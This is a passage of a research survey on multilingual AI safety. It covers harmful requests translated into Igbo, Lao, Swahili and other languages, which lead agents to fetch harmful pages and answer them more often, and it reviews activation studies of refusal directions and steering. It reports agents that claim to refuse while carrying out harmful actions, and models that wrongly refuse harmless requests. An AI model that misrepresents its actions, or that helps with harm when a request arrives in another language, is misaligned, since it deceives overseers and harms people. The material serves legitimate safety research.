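For the comprehension test, the researchers showed each model the translated request without the tool or the web address, and told it not to carry out or refuse the request. The model had to summarise the request in one English sentence and label the request as harmful or not. GPT-4o then compared the summary with the original English request. It accepted the summary if the goal, object and topic matched, even if the wording was milder.

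A model that can read Igbo but can't write it could pass this test, because the summary is in English. Dahir's Somali control couldn't separate reading ability from writing ability. The test is also easier than Han and colleagues', which scored the model's account of the harm as well.

The table shows how often the models recovered the goal of the request, in per cent, and how much more often they fetched the page than they did in English, in percentage points.

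| Request language | Goal recovered: 3–14B | Goal recovered: 27–31B | Goal recovered: closed | Extra fetching: 3–14B | Extra fetching: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | – | – |
| Chinese | 93.6 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Hindi | 82.3 | 95.1 | 97.8 | 21.4 | 4.3 |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4 | 83.4 | 91.8 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Swahili | 44.0 | 78.2 | 90.8 | 28.0 | 16.0 |
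| Lao | 27.1 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 30.9 | 36.8 |
| Igbo | 10.0 | 60.1 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 34.2 |

The small models understood almost every English request and most of those in Chinese and Hindi, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. The larger open models and the closed models recovered between 60.1% and 94.7% of the goals in the lower-resource languages.

Each misunderstood request can add at most one fetch, so these figures limit how much of the extra fetching misunderstanding can explain. The small models did not understand 90% of the Igbo requests, and their fetching rose by 30.5 points, so misunderstanding could account for all of the rise. It can't account for all of the rise in the closed models. They failed to understand 8% of the Haitian Creole requests and 5% of the Lao ones, yet their fetching rose by 40.5 and 36.8 points. Even in Igbo, the closed models'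 weakest language, fetching rose by more than the share of requests they misunderstood.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for much of two of these figures. It fetched the page for 39.5% of the English requests and for every request in Lao and Haitian Creole, although it understood at least 97% of them. Without Gemini, the closed models' rise in Lao would be about 29 points, still several times the share of requests that the other three models didn't understand.

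The harmful-or-not labels support the same conclusion. The closed models labelled 83.7% of all the Haitian Creole requests as harmful and fetched the page for about 79% of all of them. These two groups must overlap, so for at least 60% of the requests, the models fetched the page and also labelled the request harmful in the other prompt.

The small models were less reliable at labelling requests even when they understood them. They marked only 67.0% of the English requests as harmful, perhaps partly because models don't class copying protected text as harm. Models could also label a request correctly without understanding it. When the two 27–31B models couldn't summarise an Igbo request, they still marked it as harmful about half the time, judging from the published rates. They may have reacted to an alarming word.

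The main weakness of the comprehension test is that it takes place in a separate prompt. That prompt tells the model that it is a safety classifier and that its only job is to analyse the request. A model may read more carefully in that role than when it is given a web address and a task to complete. A model that passes the test can work out what a request is meant to achieve, but it may not have done so when it decided to fetch the page.

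### Harmful answers to understood requests

The researchers then matched each model's comprehension result for a request with the harmfulness of its answer after fetching the page, and compared the translated requests with their English versions. The table leaves out the copyright tasks because a harmful answer to one of those may only be a copy of the page. Each cell gives the unsafe rate in per cent, first for the English version and then for the translation.

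| Models | Request languages | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | Chinese, Hindi | 64.4 → 64.1 | 64.4 → 52.5 |
| Open, 3–14B | Four lower-resource | 67.9 → 71.0 | 63.8 → 53.7 |
| Open, 27–31B | Four lower-resource | 48.2 → 52.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| Closed | Chinese, Hindi | 55.5 → 67.8 | – |
| Closed | Four lower-resource | 47.8 → 67.1 | 42.7 → 70.7 |

The small models' unsafe rate stayed about level on the requests they understood and fell by 10 to 12 points on those they didn't. This is direct evidence for safety-by-failure, which Malik and colleagues had to infer from the answers.

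The result depends on removing the copyright tasks. With those included, the small models' unsafe rate in the lower-resource languages fell on understood requests too, from 79.8% to 69.4%. It still fell more on misunderstood requests, from 71.9% to 55.8%, but the contrast was much weaker. Removing the copyright tasks is reasonable, since copying out a page is a different kind of failure from helping with a crime.

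Even when the small models missed the goal of a request, more than half of their answers were harmful. A likely reason is that the page was in English. A model that can't read an Igbo request can still summarise the directly useful material on the page or use it to guess what the user wanted. Such an answer is more likely to count as unsafe because the scoring only requires it to engage with the request and offer related content without precautions. Text-only tests don't include a page, so misunderstanding probably lowers the unsafe rate more in those tests.

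The English page may also explain why the closed models' unsafe rate rose from 42.7% to 70.7% on requests they had not understood, slightly more than on requests they had understood. This is the most surprising result in the table, because the rate should have fallen if misunderstanding made the models safer.

The clearest evidence that models help with harmful requests they understand comes from Chinese and Hindi. The closed models understood about 98% of the requests in these languages, nearly as many as in English, but gave harmful answers more often. They also fetched slightly more pages, so some of the increase could have come from a change in which requests got as far as an answer. Among requests that the same model took that far in both languages, including the copyright tasks, the unsafe rate was still 22 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English and 19 points higher in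 Hindi.

The language of the answer probably explains part of this. The closed models usually answered Chinese or Hindi requests in the language of the request, and requiring them to answer English requests in Chinese or Hindi raised their unsafe rate by 12 points.

### Refusal, language deflection and realization failure

The researchers had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sort the answers that the judge had scored as safe into four types:

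- *Genuine refusal*: the model rejects the task, warns the user or offers something safe instead.
- *Language deflection*: the model declines because of the language, for example by saying that it can't read the page.
- *Realization failure*: the model doesn't produce a usable answer to the request. Its answer may be too general, about the wrong task or incoherent.
- *Harm-like*: the answer contains some harmful help after all, in the view of this second judge.

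When the small models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of their safe answers were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were language deflections or realization failures. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals, and 79.2% were language deflections or realization failures. For the larger open models and the closed models, between 70% and 91% of the safe answers were genuine refusals in every language.

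Refusals can't always be told apart from failures, because a model might answer vaguely to avoid helping. If vague answers don't count as failures, the share of deflections and failures in the small models falls from 51.5% to 34.5% in Chinese and Hindi, and from 79.2% to 62.5% in Igbo and Swahili. The Igbo and Swahili result is therefore fairly secure, but in Chinese and Hindi genuine refusals could be slightly more common than failures.

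For the experiment with translated requests, the researchers combined the audit with the unsafe rates to estimate what happened after each fetch. The figures are percentages, with each model counting equally:

| Models | Request language | Understood | Harmful | Refused | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14B | English | 99.0 | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Open, 3–14B | Chinese, Hindi | 87.8 | 58.4 | 26.4 | 14.7 |
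| Open, 3–14B | Four lower-resource | 32.0 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| Open, 27–31B | English | 99.7 | 56.0 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| Open, 27–31B | Four lower-resource | 78.7 | 62.8 | 24.6 | 9.5 |
| Closed | English | 99.8 | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Closed | Chinese, Hindi | 98.3 | 67.2 | 28.2 | 3.1 |
| Closed | Four lower-resource | 87.6 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 |

The small models gave harmful answers about 12 points less often in the lower-resource languages than in English. They refused about as often but failed 14 points more often. The closed models rarely failed in either case, but in the lower-resource languages they refused less often and gave harmful answers more often.

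The small models' refusal rate is puzzling, since they refused about a quarter of the time in languages where they understood a third of the requests. They may have refused some of those requests in response to the English page, which was openly about the harmful subject.

The small models' failures also didn't make the whole process safer. These models fetched so many more pages outside English that the share of all requests ending in a harmful answer rose by 7 to 9 percentage points in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The share didn't clearly change in the other three languages.

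Averages for the 27–31B group combine two very different models. Of Qwen-3.5-27B's safe answers to translated and English requests, 86.9% were genuine refusals, compared with 30.3% of Gemma-4-31B's. The audit found some harmful help in another 26.3% of Gemma's safe answers.

A model may also not fetch a page for reasons other than refusal. When the closed models didn't fetch in Lao or Haitian Creole, every non-empty answer the researchers audited was a refusal. For the small models, 65.5% of such answers in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole were refusals. Many of the rest were confused or said the model couldn't read the language.

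### How reliable the results are

The admission figures are the most reliable part of the study, because no judge model is needed to tell whether a fetch happened. The unsafe rates are less certain. Native speakers checked the scores from the judge, GPT-4o, in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. In those four languages, a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did and agreed with it on 73% to 86% of answers. Nobody checked by hand how the safe answers were sorted, and the researchers couldn't find suitable native speakers to check the translated requests.

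The small models often fetched the page but gave no final answer. Llama-3.1-8B fetched the page for all 296 Lao requests, but the judge could score only 69 answers. The two Qwen-2.5 models supplied about three quarters of the small models' scored answers in the lower-resource languages, so the match between comprehension and harm among small models mostly reflects those two models.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, which government institutes from several countries ran jointly on two agents in English and eight other languages, including Hindi and Kiswahili. Native speakers validated the translations. Human annotators labelled every outcome, with a separate label for technical failures that made safety impossible to judge. They also recorded whether an agent's words matched its actions, since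 an agent can claim to refuse while it carries out the task.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, tested 30 models on 108 harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out job applicants by sex, in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Most versions of each request also included a sentence of social pressure. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it showed this mismatch, performing the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The exact figure is uncertain because the judge sometimes confused these cases with plain compliance.

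When the instructions told the models to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 performed harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often and 12 showed no difference. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 1.2% in English and 40.2% in Hindi. A control with harmless tasks suggests that models rarely avoided harmful actions just because they used the tools poorly. Models completed 82.8% of the harmless tasks, and the rate of harmful action barely changed when the researchers counted only cases in which the model had completed the matching harmless task. These results support the idea that language affects what agents do as well as what they write, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requests without a systematic human check.

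Bonás and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 made no substantive tool calls on harmful requests, although in the other study it fetched the page for 21% of the English requests and 77% of the Igbo ones. Part of the difference may be that Lumen-bench has no language as low-resource as Igbo, but the kind of action probably matters too. Lumen-bench's tools can delete files or change a hiring system, and its count of substantive calls excludes lookups. A model may be willing to read a page about a harmful subject but not to carry out a harmful action.

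The closed models in the web-page study all date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no substantive calls on harmful requests in Lumen-bench. But greater caution doesn't necessarily remove the difference between languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy also tested o4-mini, a reasoning model they left out of their averages. It fetched the page for 1.7% of the harmful requests in English, 16.9% in Igbo and 18.9% in Lao.

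## Harm recognised but not refused: measurements inside three models in 23 languages

The web-page study tested comprehension in a separate prompt, so a model that passed the test may still have not recognised the harm when responding to the request itself. With an open model, researchers can examine the activations it computes while processing the same request that it answers or refuses.

When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request in Swahili, its activations may carry too little information about the harm to trigger a refusal, or they may carry enough and the model fails to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They show that the activations usually contain information separating harmful requests from everyday ones, but it is less clear that this information amounts to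 recognising harm.

### The case for a weak signal

Some of the best evidence for the first explanation comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that made XSafety. They built PolyRefuse, a data set that combines harmful requests from three English test sets with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks for training chat models. They then translated the data into 13 other languages with Google Translate.

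The researchers gave three open models 572 harmful requests in each language. In five of the languages, they also used the silhouette score to measure how well the activations of harmful and harmless requests separated into two groups. The score compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

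| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: complied, % | Silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: complied, % | Silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: complied, % | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

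In every model, English had the highest silhouette score, meaning that the activations for harmful and harmless requests were most cleanly separated in English. Gemma complied with harmful requests more often in languages where the two groups were less cleanly separated. In plots of the activations, the harmful requests that a model had complied with lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it had refused. Wang and colleagues concluded that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse.

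Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation in Llama and Qwen. Llama complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet it separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the silhouette score, but still lie close to the harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. They also measured at the layer where refusal takes shape, which they describe as downstream of recognising harm, so the signal could have been stronger in earlier layers.

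Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared models before and after the training that teaches them to avoid harmful answers. They used toxic and non-toxic sentences in four languages and measured how much of the variation in the models' activations was between the two groups. In Llama 2, this share rose from 0.8% to 61.2% in English, but by only about 27 points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese. In a harder test, where the toxic and non-toxic versions of a sentence differed by as little as one or two words, the two groups still separated in English but not in Hindi.

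This suggests that safety training creates much of the separation, and does so mostly for English when the training is mostly in English. But Verma and Bharadwaj tested toxic sentences, not requests for harmful help, and included no low-resource languages. A more recent paper, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, makes the same diagnosis for low-resource languages, where harmful requests lie closer to harmless ones than they do in English.

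### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues and extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, again using Google Translate. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, with the same boundaries as MultiJail. Ten are high-resource, seven are medium-resource and six are low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

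Each model answered 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent:

| Model | Harmful requests: high | Medium | Low | Harmless requests: high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
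| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9.8 |

The models refused harmful requests half as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, while their refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 1% to 10%. Refusal selectivity, the difference between the two rates, therefore fell from about 87 percentage points to 34.

Resource level explains only part of the variation. Llama refused 57.0% of the harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and Gemma refused 86.2% in Swahili but 54.9% in Burmese. The models refused unusually many harmless requests in Yoruba. Qwen refused 43.5% of the harmful requests and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals in Yoruba probably had little to do with harm.

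Aziz and colleagues told the judge to count garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, and they didn't report how often answers were unsafe. Some of Qwen's non-refusals in Amharic may therefore have been nonsense. The judge also somewhat overestimated refusal. On 600 answers in the low-resource languages, it agreed with human annotators 92.5% of the time but counted 146 refusals to their 127.

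### A score for harmfulness

To see what the models registered about the requests, Aziz and colleagues recorded the activation h(x) at the last token of each request x, at one layer of the model. If μ_H is the average activation for harmful requests and μ_N the average for harmless ones, the harmfulness direction v is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The double bars stand for the length of the difference, so dividing by it gives v a length of 1. The harmfulness score of a request is then

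s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in v and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request at (2, 3) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so this request is slightly closer to the harmless average.

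Wang and colleagues computed the same difference and called it the refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from the ten high-resource languages together, so it contains no information from Swahili or Amharic. If the models represented harm differently in those two languages, or not at all, the scores shouldn't separate harmful from harmless requests in them.

When the researchers removed this direction from the models' activations at different layers, refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to near zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two. This shows that refusal in those languages depends on the direction. The researchers measured the scores at the layer where removing it had the greatest effect (15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama).

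The *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of request. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including many in which the models rarely refused, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above chance.

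A direction learned from languages such as English, French and Chinese therefore carries over to Swahili and Khmer. Most of the missing refusals can't be due to a complete absence of the signal.

### Why a good AUC can go with few refusals

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a decision to refuse also depends on how high they are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses any request scoring above 6. In English, three harmful requests score 8, 9 and 10, and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3. In Burmese, the harmful requests score 4, 5 and 7, and the harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2. The AUC is 1 in both languages because every harmful request outscores every harmless one, but the model refuses all three harmful requests in English and only one in Burmese. With a threshold of 3, it would refuse all the harmful requests in both languages.

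Aziz and colleagues found a shift of this kind in all three models. Harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. They concluded that the models still separate harmful from harmless requests, but that harmful requests too often score below the threshold for refusal. They call this a failure of calibration. The threshold is a simplification, because later layers turn the activations into an answer without a fixed cut-off that anyone can read out.

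The researchers then tested whether a stronger signal would produce more refusals by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations in increasing amounts. Refusals of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages too. Qwen's refusal rate peaked at a larger addition in those languages than in the high-resource ones. This fits the idea that the signal starts weaker in low-resource languages and that the later layers can still respond to it.

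These results are closer to the weak-representation view than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues found that unrefused harmful requests lay between the harmful and harmless groups, as would be expected if their harmfulness scores had fallen. Both research teams found a weaker signal, but they disagree about whether it would still be strong enough for a model to refuse on.

Whether a lower threshold would restore refusals depends partly on which scores fall. If harmful and harmless requests in Burmese all scored five points lower than in English, a threshold five points lower would restore the English refusal rates exactly. If mainly the harmful scores fall, the two groups move closer together, and a lower threshold that catches more harmful requests also refuses more harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues describe a fall in the harmful scores. An AUC of 0.85 also means that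 in 15% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmless request scores higher, which no threshold can correct.

### A classifier that supplies the decision

If a model has information about harmfulness in a new language but it is badly calibrated, a simple classifier should be able to use it after seeing a few examples in that language. Aziz and colleagues first kept the harmfulness direction fixed and adjusted only the threshold. One or two harmful requests and as many harmless ones from the new language were often enough to move the threshold into a useful range. Computing a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well.

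Their full classifier uses more of the activation. The researchers computed a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and measured every request along ten axes that together cover those directions. They then fitted a logistic regression, which labels a request harmful if a weighted sum of the ten measurements, with learned weights, is above a threshold. With examples from the new language, the classifier beat a control that used a random direction and the same examples in all three models, so its accuracy doesn't come from the threshold alone.

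When a request is labelled harmful, the method adds the high-resource harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which should make the model refuse. When a request is labelled harmless, the method removes the direction to prevent an unnecessary refusal. The amount added is the same for every language and comes from the range of scores in the high-resource languages.

The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones. CAST adds a refusal signal when a request's activation resembles those of harmful examples, and AdaSteer calculates for each request how strongly to push the model towards refusing. In the main comparison, all three methods had the same high-resource training data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The results for the six low-resource languages, in per cent and averaged over the three models, were:

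| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues' classifier | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

The classifier had the highest selectivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The most useful figure is the method's gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models. Its lead over CAST is less informative because CAST did slightly worse than the unmodified models. AdaSteer's score of 6.8 may reflect poor adaptation to the new data, since the version its developers released averaged about 29.

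The gain doesn't come from the threshold alone. The 64 target-language examples also helped train the classifier's weights, along with the much larger high-resource set. In Qwen and Gemma, the high-resource signal was usable without any target-language examples, raising selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 and from 60.1 to 75.6 respectively. In Llama, selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without those examples and rose to 41.5 with them.

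The shift also seems to be partly shared between low-resource languages. A Gemma classifier trained with examples from one of them worked almost as well on the others, with an average F1 score of 0.908, compared with 0.912 on the same language. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, and a perfect score is 1. In Qwen, the score fell further between languages, from 0.843 to 0.792.

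Aziz and colleagues report that the intervention didn't damage the models' general abilities, because their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed. However, most of the scores were between 23% and 30% both before and after the intervention. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options, so the scores had little room to fall. The low scores don't prove that the models understood nothing. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, but it refused 86.2% of the harmful Swahili requests and 1.0% of the harmless ones, which it could hardly have done without understanding a good deal.

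### The harmful requests that still got no refusal

The intervention closed just over half of the gap in harmful refusals between the low- and high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues sorted the remaining failures into requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, and requests that it had labelled harmful but that the model still didn't refuse after the addition. The first three columns show the share of harmful requests refused, and the last two divide up the remaining failures, all in per cent:

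| Model | Low-resource, before | Low-resource, after | High-resource, before | Failures: classifier error | Failures: no refusal after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 62.7 | 85.6 | 32.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 48.0 | 83.5 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Gemma refused 99% of the harmful requests that the classifier had labelled correctly. Nearly all of its few failures were on requests the classifier had missed. Either the threshold was slightly wrong for those requests or the activations contained too little information about the harm. The second would be a failure of representation.

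Qwen refused only about 70% of the harmful requests that the classifier had labelled correctly, and Llama 61%. A better threshold wouldn't help with the rest, because the classifier had already labelled them correctly. The addition may have been too small, since its size was based on scores in high-resource languages and Qwen needed a larger one in low-resource languages. The models may also have lost the signal in later layers.

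The models may also have failed to refuse because they could not express a refusal in the language, but the AdaSteer results make this unlikely to be the main reason, at least for Qwen. The released version of AdaSteer made Qwen refuse 71.9% of the harmful Amharic requests and 81.6% of the harmless ones. Qwen can evidently respond to Amharic with something the judge accepts as a refusal, but it is difficult to make it refuse only the harmful requests.

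The harmful requests that the models still did not refuse tended to lie close to the classifier's threshold, as did the harmless requests that the intervention caused them to refuse. One would expect this if the harmful and harmless groups partly overlap. It also agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that unrefused requests lie between the groups.

### Harm or topic?

The harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse are easy for the classifier to tell apart because they cover very different topics. The harmful ones ask for help with crimes and violence, and the harmless ones are ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A model that knew only the Swahili words for "bomb" and "steal" could give many of the harmful requests a high score without understanding them.

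Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this objection in English and nine other languages. They trained classifiers on the activations of English requests and applied them to translations, using two sets of requests. The easy set paired harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the sources of PolyRefuse, with Alpaca instructions. The hard set came from XSTest, in which harmless requests are worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

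The table gives the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B, which Aziz and colleagues also used, and in Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed to be multilingual:

| Language | Qwen: easy | Qwen: hard | Aya: easy | Aya: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
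| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the English classifier worked almost perfectly in every language on the easy set, much as Aziz and colleagues had found. On the hard set, it still worked in English, French and Hindi, but lost much of its accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and was close to guessing in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that a high AUC on easy requests can't show that a model's representation of harm survives translation.

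The result is strong evidence that topic and wording account for much of the separation in PolyRefuse. Request length also contributes a little. A classifier that used only length had an AUC of 0.688 on the easy set and 0.534 on the hard one.

Balani and Panda's experiment doesn't fully support their stronger claim that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in low-resource languages. A classifier trained only on English can fail in Amharic because the model represents the distinction between harmful and harmless requests differently there, and a classifier trained on Amharic examples might have found it. This is the problem of calibration and direction that Aziz and colleagues raised, at a finer level of detail.

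Translation is also a greater risk with the hard set. If a translation system renders "kill" literally, a harmless question about a computer program may become a question about violence, or make no sense. Balani and Panda used back-translation to check for such errors. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, but in Qwen, AUC fell by 0.21 for Telugu and only 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese. Amharic had the worst translations by far, so its result is the least reliable. The check can also miss the most relevant mistakes, because a word that was translated too literally may translate back into the original English word.

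Another test suggests that the classifiers rely on obvious wording. Aziz and colleagues tried them on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and three regional languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests) of about 90% for Qwen and Gemma and 71% for Llama. They did worst on leaks of private information, misleading claims and excessive reliance on chatbots, where Aziz and colleagues observe that the language is less direct than in requests about weapons or crime. The harmless requests still came from Alpaca, so even the good results were for an easy comparison.

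A signal for topic would still be useful, because a model that detects the word "bomb" in a Swahili request could respond more cautiously. Many models that refuse such requests in English may also be reacting to the word. But detecting a topic falls short of understanding the request. In the web-page study, small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two from the Qwen-2.5 family, could state the goal of only 44% of the Swahili requests, even though an English classifier applied to Qwen's activations separates harmful from everyday Swahili requests almost perfectly. Those activations could support what Han and colleagues call a reflexive refusal, even if the model hasn't worked out what the user wanted.

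### Information that the model may not use

A classifier can also find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. An activation with thousands of numbers reflects many properties of a text, and most of them don't affect whether the model refuses. The difference in scores between harmful and harmless requests therefore doesn't show that the model uses this distinction when it generates an answer.

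Qwen's results in Amharic are the clearest example. Qwen refused harmful requests no more often than harmless ones (4.4% against 5.4%), yet the classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests correctly. This could equally mean that Qwen recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, or that the classifier recognises the harm and Qwen doesn't.

The intervention raised the refusal rate for harmful Amharic requests to 32.2%, and the rate for harmless ones was 10.4%. But for 52.1% of the harmful requests, the classifier labelled the request harmful and the method added the direction, and the model still did not refuse. The failure in Amharic therefore involves much more than a misplaced threshold.

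The experiments that add the direction give better evidence than the AUC about whether the model uses the harmfulness signal, because they change its behaviour. They show that the later layers can turn a strong signal into a refusal in low-resource languages, but not that the model's own, weaker signal would have been sufficient. In the full method, the external classifier selects which requests should be refused, and adding the direction produces the refusals. The same addition would also have produced refusals if someone had labelled the requests by hand.

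A more direct test would leave out the classifier and add the same amount of the direction to every request in a language, harmful or harmless. If calibration were the whole problem, this would push most harmful requests over the model's threshold for refusing and leave most harmless ones below it. The published tests that add increasing amounts of the direction cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether this happens. AdaSteer's results in Amharic are a reason to doubt it, since the method made Qwen refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones, though AdaSteer uses different directions and varies the amount.

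The calibration account is much more convincing for Gemma. Before the intervention, it already refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones in all six low-resource languages, by 36 to 85 points. Its activations therefore contained a signal that already led to refusals, but not often enough. A moderate intervention in the right cases raised its refusals of harmful requests close to the high-resource level.

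### What the paper's title claims

Aziz and colleagues say in their title that safety failures in low-resource languages are failures of action, not representation. In the abstract, they say that the safety decision's calibration fails to transfer, not the underlying representation. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they say that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, that the scores can weaken or shift, and that some of the remaining failures are mistakes by their own classifier. They add that the gaps in the models they studied reflect a failure to act more than a missing representation.

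The evidence supports the paper's conclusion better than its title. A model's representation of harm can be weak or coarse, somewhere between missing and intact. Such a representation may separate bomb-making from baking but not a dangerous request from a harmless one that uses the same words. The results for most of the low-resource languages fit this description, though Gemma's are closer to an intact representation and Qwen's in Amharic are closer to a missing one. A few examples in a new language may therefore repair many plain failures, but the model may still judge borderline requests badly.

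Findings from other models are mixed. Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, and also concluded that its missing refusals are not a failure to detect harm. In the model's middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A shared direction makes a shared signal possible but doesn't guarantee high scores along it. By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports only a weak connection between harmful requests in African languages and the English safety signal.

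## Four African languages in which little of the English signal remains

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages still mostly scored higher than harmless ones along a direction computed from high-resource languages. In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, almost every combination of language and model had less than a tenth of the English signal. The studies share two languages and two models, so it is possible to check where they really conflict.

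### Literal and adapted requests

A native speaker might phrase a request quite differently from a translation of the English one, so Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA, a data set with two versions of each harmful request. They ran Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline, through Google Translate. Co-authors who were native speakers corrected the output to produce the literal version. They then reworded each request to suit local usage and culture, which gave the adapted version, and reviewed one another's work.

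Some adaptations are very small. In a Swahili request about a fraudulent bank account, only the word for "fake" changed. Others change the meaning. In one Hausa pair, a question about American Indians became one about people of Indian origin born in America.

The researchers gave the requests to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the activation at the last token of each request. They used a fourth model, AfriqueQwen-8B, only in plots of the activations and in a review of sample answers. That model has extra pretraining on African languages but no safety training. The main results come entirely from activations, so they don't measure whether any model refused or gave harmful help.

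### The retained component

To see how much of the English signal survives in another language, Oppong and colleagues compared r_E, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in English, with r_L, the same difference in the other language. The *retained component* is

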